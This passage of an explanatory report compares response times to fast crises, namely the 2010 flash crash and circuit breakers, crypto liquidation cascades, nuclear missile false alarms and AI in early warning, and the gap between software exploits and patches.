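Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They wondered whether the prices were a data error, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a balanced position. Several feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned with less generous offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

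Each of these pauses was sensible for the firm that made it. But when a market maker pauses alone, its offers to buy disappear while everyone else can keep selling. At the same time, small investors' stop orders were adding to the sales, and firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves were sending them to the exchanges instead.

Some shares soon had no serious offers left. Orders were then filled at stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Some trades were at a penny and others at $100,000. Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60 percent away from it.

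The exchange's pause had a different effect from the firms' pauses because it stopped sellers as well as buyers. A market maker that pauses protects itself but harms whoever still has to sell, whereas patching a computer protects it and also slightly slows a worm's spread to other computers.

The same firms also ended the crisis without anyone ordering them to. They returned to the market as they finished checking their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most securities were trading at reasonable prices. This decentralized response took a quarter of an hour, which is quick by human standards but was far too late for the people whose orders had gone through at a penny.

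### Undoing the damage

Share indices closed about 3 percent down, a bad but not disastrous fall for one day. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., so anyone who had sold a share for a penny got it back.

The crash was extremely fast but largely reversible, so the time available to respond depended on the aim. Only a defence already in place could have stopped shares from ever trading at absurd prices, but people working at an ordinary pace could still prevent lasting losses that evening.

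The exchanges could not reverse every loss. An investor whose stop order had sold a share at half its value had to bear the loss, because the drop was smaller than the 60 percent cut-off for cancelling trades. The prospect of cancellations had also discouraged buyers during the crash, since a firm that bought a share cheaply and sold another against it might have only one of the two trades cancelled. Many firms complained to the regulators' staffs that the exchanges' process for choosing the cut-off was opaque. The SEC approved clearer rules that September so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand.

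### Circuit breakers and 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically after a large price move. The US had market-wide breakers in 2010, but the crash did not trigger them. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges introduced breakers for individual shares, and they later replaced these with a system called limit up-limit down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes that system in detail.

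| Pause | What triggers it | Duration | Who stops trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' own pauses, 2010 | The firm's own limits | Until the firm decides to return | That firm |
| E-Mini Stop Logic, 2010 | Danger of a chain of price falls | 5 seconds | Everyone trading the E-Mini |
| Single-share breakers, from June 2010 | A 10 percent move within 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Everyone trading that share |
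| Limit up-limit down | Best price stuck at a limit for over 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes | Everyone trading that security |
| Market-wide breaker, first level in 2015 | A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | 15 minutes | Everyone trading US shares |

Under limit up-limit down, each security has a price band around its average price over roughly the last five minutes. For most large shares and funds, the band extends 5 percent above and below that average, and it is twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. Trades cannot take place outside the band, which rules out sales at a penny even before any pause begins.

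The system had a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after turmoil in Asian markets. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and had passed its opening price again by 9:40. The market-wide breaker, which should trip at a 7 percent fall, did not trip. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, attributes this to how the index was calculated. It used prices from each share's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. For the rest, the index still used Friday's prices, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent.

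This was a delay in detection by an automatic defence. It probably did little harm that day, because the market began to recover within minutes and a 15-minute halt would have lasted longer than the worst of the fall. In a longer crash, a circuit breaker that relies on old prices could be a serious problem.

The pauses for individual securities had the opposite fault and went off too often. They halted 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. Gerig and Murphy found that both a rush of trading and a shortage of waiting orders made a halt more likely. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely. But six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent shortly after opening, and only one of the six triggered a pause.

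A price band can also hold back a recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share, but panic selling has brought the average price of the fund's shares over the last five minutes down to $75. With a 10 percent band around that average, the shares cannot trade above $82.50, so buyers who know what they are worth hit the upper limit and may trigger another pause.

NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of these funds, also had its own narrow price limits. FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff found these limits slowed the rebound after halts and may have caused further delays. Exchanges had common rules for halting trading but not for reopening it. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, by the fund industry's trade body, ICI, argues that the post-2010 rules moderated the market's reaction but did not cover reopening.

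### Crypto markets without a common pause

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after sudden news about tariffs, they went through what *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) calls a record liquidation cascade.

Much crypto trading uses perpetual futures, which never expire and let traders bet with far more money than they put down. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains what happens when such a bet goes wrong. A trader who puts down $1,000 to buy $10,000 worth of a coin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10 percent. The exchange therefore liquidates the position, selling it without asking the trader. These sales can lower the price further and trigger more liquidations, much as stop orders can trigger one another.

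If liquidation still leaves an uncovered loss, the exchange resorts to auto-deleveraging, closing profitable positions and using some of the profit to cover it. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* dates the start of the 10 October cascade to 20:50 UTC. On the exchange Hyperliquid, a burst of auto-deleveraging came between 21:16 and 21:21. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way over the day in the coins studied. Bitcoin and two other major coins fell by roughly 10 to 20 percent, and several thinly traded ones by more than half.

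Auto-deleveraging is a pre-installed defence, but it protects the exchange's ability to pay, so it resembles the market makers' pauses of 2010 more than the halt in the E-Mini. It leaves traders free to keep selling on other exchanges.

Losses are also harder to reverse in crypto markets. The US stock exchanges could meet after the close and cancel trades. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that officials often cannot recover crypto assets later because owners hold them directly, so an exchange has to cover any shortfall by rule during the crisis. A late response can therefore do less after a crypto crash than after an equally fast fall in share prices.

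This doesn't prove that a shared pause would have prevented the losses. The tariff news was a reason for some prices to fall and stay down, whereas the sudden drop in 2010 had no comparable news behind it. Heavily indebted traders could still have been unable to pay when trading resumed.

### Crashes that last a second or two

Smaller crashes happen often, usually in a single share. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts that Nanex, a market data company, drew attention to them in late 2010 and blamed high-frequency trading. Nanex defines them as price moves in one direction, up or down, of more than 0.8 percent, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds.

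The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues saw these events as ultrafast cascades among trading machines. If they are right, one program's trade provokes the next, and the damage builds up in many steps that are too quick for a person to interrupt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had the same kind of event in mind when they gave ultrafast markets as an example of an extreme timescale.

Braun and colleagues, in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), traced 60 percent of the mini flash crashes of 2007 and 2008 each to one large order that ran through the available offers. In these cases a single trader bought or sold too much at once, without setting off a chain reaction.

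Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended the work to 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021, by which time machines did almost all the trading. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Part of the rise came from American Airlines, which alone accounted for 444 events on one day in January 2021, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. The biggest jumps tended to come with small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before the event began. Both patterns suggest that the order book had briefly emptied. Henrichs and colleagues think that cancelled orders leave gaps in the book, and that an order from anyone, human or machine, can then make the price jump.

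The evidence favours Braun's explanation for many of these events, perhaps most. Cascades could still explain some of them, because 40 percent of the early cases had no single large order behind them, and Henrichs and colleagues, who did not have the full order book, do not rule out other mechanisms.

People are too slow to respond whether the cause is a cascade or a single oversized order, but the two call for different defences. A brake that acts within milliseconds might interrupt a cascade. It would be useless against one oversized order, because the harm arrives in a single step, so a check on orders before they reach the market would help more. Today's circuit breakers don't address these events, since limit up-limit down waits 15 seconds and tolerates moves of several percent.

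Unlike the large crash, the mini crashes also don't always reverse. Henrichs and colleagues followed prices for up to 100 trades afterwards and found that most stayed near the extreme they had reached, although a few recovered after a single trade.

### Trading by AI

The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed a fixed rule and would not count as AI today. Conventional automation had already made markets too fast for people to supervise each trade. Newer systems may add the risk that many traders reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

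Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, examine this with a mathematical model. Each trader must either run, by selling or withdrawing funds, or stay. Staying costs c and pays b if no crisis comes. There is a crisis if the share of traders who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. AI traders always get out when they try to, whereas human traders, who are slower, manage it with probability p. If AI traders make up a share μ of the market, a crisis happens whenever θ is below

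θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c is half of b and human traders get out 60 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.3 with no AI traders, 0.4 if half the traders are AI, and 0.5 if all of them are. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the all-human market and collapse in the mixed one. Traders who can leave quickly have more reason to run, and their running makes it riskier for everyone else to stay.

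Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems tend to rely on similar data and designs, which makes it easier for them all to run at once. They expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. This forecast rests on how fast AI can analyse and trade, with the flash crash as a precedent. The formula doesn't establish it, because it contains no measure of time and represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. They also think AI could steady markets when shocks are small and the authorities are well prepared. Their proposals include AI systems for the authorities and crisis facilities that operate automatically.

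Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the same worry in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, warning that AI agents might respond alike to the same trigger and amplify a panic (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her warning is a forecast, and the effect of AI agents on a real crash is still largely untested. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features could lead agents to herd.

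Breeden suggests considering market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Their scope matters because a switch that disconnected only the AI agents could repeat the mistake of 2010 if those agents were also the main buyers. A market-wide switch would still need current prices to trigger it and an agreed way to reopen trading, both of which were missing in August 2015.

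She also doubts that keeping a human in the loop for everything an agent does will be realistic. It has not been realistic in US share trading for years. Henrichs and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92 percent of the volume in 2019. People still set the limits beforehand, and after a halt they can check whether the prices are real, as the market makers' staff did in 2010.

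## Nuclear missile warning and the cost of false alarms

US satellites can detect a ballistic missile about a minute after launch, but a warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Network operators could at least filter a worm's traffic, and stock exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles can get some aircraft and commanders to safety and order a counterattack, but has almost no way to stop the missiles.

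### Where the minutes go

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what American officials would do in that time.

| Step | Minutes after launch |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are that it is an attack | 4 |
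| Officials contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach | 4 to 9 |
| The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president | 9 to 10 |
| The president deliberates | 10 to 17 |
| The president gives an order and proves his or her identity | 17 to 17.5 |
| The Pentagon sends the order, and crews verify it | 18 to 22 |
| US land-based missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 |
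| US missile warheads hit Russia | 50 to 60 |

That leaves about seven minutes for the decision. The advisers may not be much help. Blair notes that some fail to join the call in time even in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Military commanders give advice, but only the president has the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

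The best evidence also comes late, because ground radars confirm the attack only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this second source of evidence a fundamental feature of the system. Satellites detect heat and radars track solid objects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

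Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave much less time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the warning from the coastal radars of the 1960s at three to seven minutes. On Blair's schedule, officials finish briefing the president nine minutes after detection, so with that little warning the missiles could land before the briefing ended. Satellites now detect these launches earlier than the old radars did, but the missiles' flight time has not increased. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

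At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, learned that a west coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would come down off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the US nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) describes wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. No second radar confirmed the missile, and the predicted time of impact passed. The first radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

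### Why retaliation does not stop the harm

American warheads would reach Russia at least 20 minutes after Russian warheads began to land in the United States. They might destroy weapons that Russia had not yet fired, but they could not stop the ones that had already landed. In the inequality, the detection delay is one minute, but the response time has no useful value because retaliation is not a countermeasure that prevents the harm.

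States therefore rely on deterrence, which means persuading an enemy not to attack by making retaliation likely and terrible enough. Deterrence is a form of prevention, since it has already failed once the missiles are in the air. It requires leaders to look ready to retaliate, so they prepare in great detail for an act that would save few of their own people.

Retaliation need not be quick for this to work, but the United States wants the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the system is built for speed because of this policy, called "Launch Under Attack". Once the president gives the order, nobody can countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that judged firing on warning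 to be the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

Submarines at sea are much harder to find than silos. In Blair's own timetable, they begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, so they could retaliate even if the president had waited. But waiting is an option only if the chain of command also survives the attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president is killed before acting, getting a valid decision from a successor will be very difficult. A study of presidential decision time by IDA, a US defence research institute, calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat.

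Missile defence is the only measure that could stop a warhead in flight. The main US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, fires an interceptor at the incoming missile. An opinion piece in New Politics quotes the analyst Joe Cirincione, who puts the money spent on the system at $63 billion. The piece also reports that interceptions fail in about half the tests, many of which are scripted and held under ideal conditions.

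Suppose each interceptor works half the time and failures are independent. Four interceptors would then stop a single warhead about 94 percent of the time, which is a real defence against a country with very few missiles. Firing four at each of 200 warheads would take 800 interceptors, and about a dozen warheads would still get through. Real failures may well share a cause, which would make the odds worse, and an attacker can add warheads or decoys. Missile defence may therefore make it possible to answer a very small attack after it begins, but a large one must still be prevented.

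### 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m., computer screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had somehow got into the live warning display. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) described what followed to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*.

The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that they were fake. But the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officials there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes. (*November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history, counts eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's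 confident assessment.) By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made officers sceptical from the start. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault.

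Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, tells a more dramatic version of the story, in which Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning, and Brzezinski is a minute away from phoning the president when the alarm proves false. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm at breakfast time, so Gates has at least the hour wrong and may have mixed up two incidents.

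Brown, the defence secretary, found the episode reassuring because people had overruled a computer's mistake. It also helped that several command posts could check the sensors for themselves. Having several observers check a warning can be valuable even when nobody would want each of them to respond on their own.

### 26 September 1983

Soviet radars could give leaders about 15 minutes of warning. In 1983 the Soviet Union added satellites that might extend this to 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, had to decide whether the launches were real.

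In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls that the system rated the missile alert's reliability as "highest". He had no fixed time limit, but he knew that every second he spent thinking left the leadership less time. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50, and knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

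Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. The satellite system was new, and Physics Today reports that he distrusted it. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly. Radar operators told him that they saw nothing, but the radars would not have picked up real missiles until about halfway through their flight, so this was weaker evidence than it sounds.

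Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors when the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up in a way the designers had not expected.

The BBC's account probably goes too far in treating Soviet retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Several levels of command stood between him and any decision, and Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so the leadership would most likely have waited for actual explosions. But Petrov could not count on that, and Forden and colleagues consider it unclear who had the authority to launch at the time.

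In 1979 the attack on the screens looked plausible, but sensor data showed that it was false. In 1983 a sensor gave the false reading, and the attack looked too small to be real. A false alarm that looked plausible and was supported by sensor data would be much harder to recognise, especially during a crisis. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would also have been dangerous if the Americans had sent only a few to kill the Soviet leadership.

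### Speed against certainty

Warning systems often produce suspicious signals. Hart and Goldwater found that from January 1979 to June 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events and another 147 (98 a year) about possible threats to North America. If a real attack came once a century, there would be about 9,800 false signals for every true one, so officers have to screen out nearly all the false ones before they can trust an alarm.

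When leaders have less time to screen a warning for false alarms, they must either act on weaker evidence or let a machine act for them, and both make it more likely that they start a nuclear war by mistake. A mistaken launch could do as much harm as the attack it was meant to answer, far more than a mistaken trading halt, which delays investors by a few minutes.

A low threshold for action is safer when the action can be reversed. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent, because bombers had only a few minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to war. But after the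 fault recurred three days later, the command told its duty officers to check NORAD's data against the sensors before acting under most conditions, accepting a small delay in exchange for fewer false alerts.

Firing missiles is different because nobody can recall them. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became part of US war planning. Before then, there had been more emphasis on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

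The Soviet Union took another approach in the 1980s with a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the firing order to the remaining missiles. This could relieve the pressure on leaders, who would not need to act on a warning alone to ensure retaliation. But it left the final decision to those few officers and a good deal of automation, which worried Blair when he learned of it.

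### AI in warning and command

People who want AI in early warning hope it will make alarms faster and more accurate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI might also detect malfunctioning sensors.

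AI could save only a limited amount of time. On Blair's schedule, the first assessment comes three minutes after detection. If AI made it instantly, the president might have ten minutes instead of seven, but the radar confirmation would arrive no sooner. The three minutes could matter more against a submarine missile, but they might still not be enough.

Better accuracy may matter more than speed, although much depends on which data the AI receives. A program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would probably have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980, but one that read only the display could have missed them. The 1983 false alarm would be harder to catch, because the system's designers had no experience of the kind of reflection that caused it, and a program trained on past launches may do badly with something new. It would also have no real mass attack to train on.

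Critics worry that leaders will trust AI too much. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgment. He adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin add that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Agahi, who also sees benefits, notes that detecting a launch is easier than judging what it means, because that judgment depends on a political and military context that AI may lack.

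These fears are mostly about the future. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although some nuclear work continues, including on the cybersecurity of command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, however, argues that integration is already under way without the safeguards to manage it.

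Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective, apart from any improvement in warning. An enemy may find automatic retaliation more believable because it doesn't depend on a person who could lose their nerve. But that also means nobody could stop it after a false alarm.

Governments have so far promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, as US secretary of state, said that AI should not decide how and when to use them. In November 2024, China joined the United States in publicly saying that people must stay in control of these weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient because states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to it.

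A person in the loop may also fail to use independent judgment. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that officers in 1980 had sensor data showing no attack but still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. On 3 June they took more than half an hour to end the alert, although everyone had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. A polished assessment from an AI system could be harder to dismiss than those numbers, particularly if nobody at headquarters could explain how the system reached it.

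Kimball wants the nuclear states to formally commit to human control, discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If leaders could safely wait until they knew whether warheads had landed, they would gain far more time than faster analysis could give them, and they would know within half an hour if the alarm was false.

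## The race between exploits and patches

The owner of a computer with a security hole is usually better off than a president with a missile warning, because a patch does stop the attack and there are often days or weeks to install it. But attackers can learn about the hole from the patch, and every organisation installs patches on its own schedule.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Usually, someone finds a flaw in a program and reports it privately to the company or project that makes the program (the vendor). The vendor writes a patch, tests it and publishes it. At about the same time, the flaw gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier. Attackers can now write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, while the owners of affected machines install the patch.

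The private stage often lasts months. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and exploit software flaws, sampled 1,417 of the programme's advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Secrecy protects owners during those months, as long as nobody else finds the flaw.

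A flaw that attackers start using before a patch exists is called a zero-day because the vendor has had no days to fix it. If they start only after the patch is out, the flaw is called an n-day.

Attackers can learn about a flaw by comparing the program before and after a patch. The changed lines show where the flaw is and often what kind of input triggers it. Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that software could automatically produce exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches. Disclosure also draws attackers who hadn't known about the flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras of attack records from 11 million computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*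 (2026) cites earlier research showing that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch each increase attacks in the short run.

Vendors publish anyway, since owners can't install a patch they don't have. Publication ends the protection of secrecy for everyone at once, but the patch protects machines only as their owners get round to it. (Slammer's victims had had six months.)

A patch can still limit the damage from a zero-day. In 2025, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more attacked it after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Quick patching could have stopped the three later groups, though not the earlier ones.

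### Minus seven days, five days, or hours

Published figures for the time to exploit disagree widely, and most come from companies that sell security products or services. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, gives a mean of minus seven days. The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), from the security vendor Rapid7, gives a median of five days. The website Zero Day Clock calculates its own figures from public databases, using a method described in its *Methodology*. These three sources each measure something different.

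| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch released | First known attack | Flaws that attackers exploited | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | US government lists it as exploited | Severe flaws published in the year studied | Median of 5 days in 2025 |
| *SoK* | Flaw published | US government lists it as exploited | Flaws listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
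| Zero Day Clock | Flaw published | First recorded sign of exploitation | Flaws with confirmed attacks | Median of 0 days in 2025 |

Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains that Mandiant counts from the release of the patch and gives zero-days a negative number, so the mean can be negative. Suppose attackers exploit six flaws 25 days before the patch and four flaws 20 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but owners had 20 days to patch four of the flaws and no patch for the other six when the attacks began.

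Rapid7 stops counting later, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies, adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA does this once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be some time after the attack. A flaw that attackers first used ten days before the patch could therefore count as minus ten days in Mandiant's figures and plus five in Rapid7's.

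The claim that the gap has shrunk to hours is harder to verify. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) attributes it to a report by Synack, a company that sells security testing. Synack's announcement (2026) gives no number of hours, and its detailed figures are about how quickly customers fix their flaws.

Zero Day Clock shows the steepest fall, from a median gap of 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025. Much of this fall probably comes from the method. The site counts an attack on a 2018 flaw even if someone discovers it eight years later. But by the site's last audit, in May 2026, no flaw published in 2025 could have shown a gap of more than about 500 days, so a median of 771 was impossible whatever attackers did. Records from the early years are also thin, because CISA's catalogue began only in 2021.

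Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, adds that a CVE is often published after the flaw is already public, which can make an ordinary attack look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while his own database had 89. Jericho works on a commercial competitor, so he has a reason to find fault, but his objection about dates is valid regardless.

Gerlach (2026), who writes for the software testing vendor StackHawk, reports in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that the site's mean for 2026 has reached minus 23 hours. The figures for recent years are too low because they leave out late attacks that haven't happened yet. Gerlach admits this but argues that it can't turn an average negative, which is wrong. If attackers exploit one flaw ten days before disclosure and another 100 days after, the mean is plus 45 days, but until the second attack happens,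 the mean is minus ten.

To compare years fairly, a study must follow every flaw for the same length of time. *SoK* does this by counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, and finds no noticeable shortening in the time to listing between 2022 and mid-July 2026. Rapid7, using the same catalogue, found that the median time fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to five in 2025. *SoK*'s comparison is more reliable, and the disagreement may come from slow cases, which had more time to turn up for 2024 than for 2025.

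There is better evidence that attackers increasingly start before a patch exists. Zero-days made up 70 percent of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's study of 2023, and the three flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that VulnCheck, a vendor of data on exploited flaws, found that almost 30 percent of exploited flaws in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entries were published, up from 24 percent. Some of these were not zero-days, because a public advisory had come out before the CVE entry. Faster patching doesn't help when no patch exists, so owners have to rely on other defences, such as keeping the vulnerable program off the open internet.

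These figures measure the time to the first known attack on anybody. Most owners are attacked later or never, so a typical owner has more time than the figures suggest. According to Zero Day Clock, about 1.5 percent of published flaws have confirmed attacks. For n-days, Gerlach cites a Google analysis in which attacks began within a day of the patch for 12 percent of the flaws, within a week for 29 percent and within a month for 56 percent. So even for flaws that attackers eventually used, an owner who patched within a week usually did so before the attacks began.

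### How long owners take

Most owners need much longer than a week. Verizon, which sells security services, studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that these organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before. They completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent. The median organisation also had more of the catalogue's flaws to fix, 16 instead of 11.

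Synack reports the opposite trend. Its customers' mean time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, a drop of 40 percent, although the company announced 47. These customers pay for ongoing searches for their flaws, so they are probably more attentive than most, and Synack has an interest in showing that they improve. Verizon's much larger sample is the better guide to organisations in general.

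Such averages can also make owners look faster at fixing flaws than they are, because an analyst who counts only fixed flaws leaves out the worst cases. The choice of average matters too. Cyentia, a research firm, gives a mean of 70 days and a median of 20 for the same set of fixed flaws. Verizon's analysis of more than a billion records avoids the first problem by including flaws that are still open. CISO Platform reports that even organisations with strong programmes have 60 to 70 percent of known exploited flaws open after seven days.

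*The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by the vendor Qualys, found that organisations fixed 88 percent of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had exploited half of the 52 before disclosure, so no patching could have been fast enough for those. Speed might have helped with the other 26, but organisations were too slow for about 20 of them. Qualys also gives the average time to exploit as minus seven days, but as minus one in another version of the report. These match Mandiant's figures for 2025 and 2024 respectively, so they are probably borrowed and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

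The race between exploits and patches concerns software that many organisations share. When a company writes its own website, nobody publishes a CVE entry or a patch for the mistakes in it. Gerlach's example is the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which lost the personal details of 156,959 customers in 2015 through three faulty web pages. Attackers had used the same weakness twice earlier that year, and nobody at the company had noticed.

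### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit came too early for AI to explain it. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, then fell to 44 and later 32, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. It reached five days in 2023, minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. Of the 70-day drop, 58 days came by 2023, when language models were still of little use for writing exploits.

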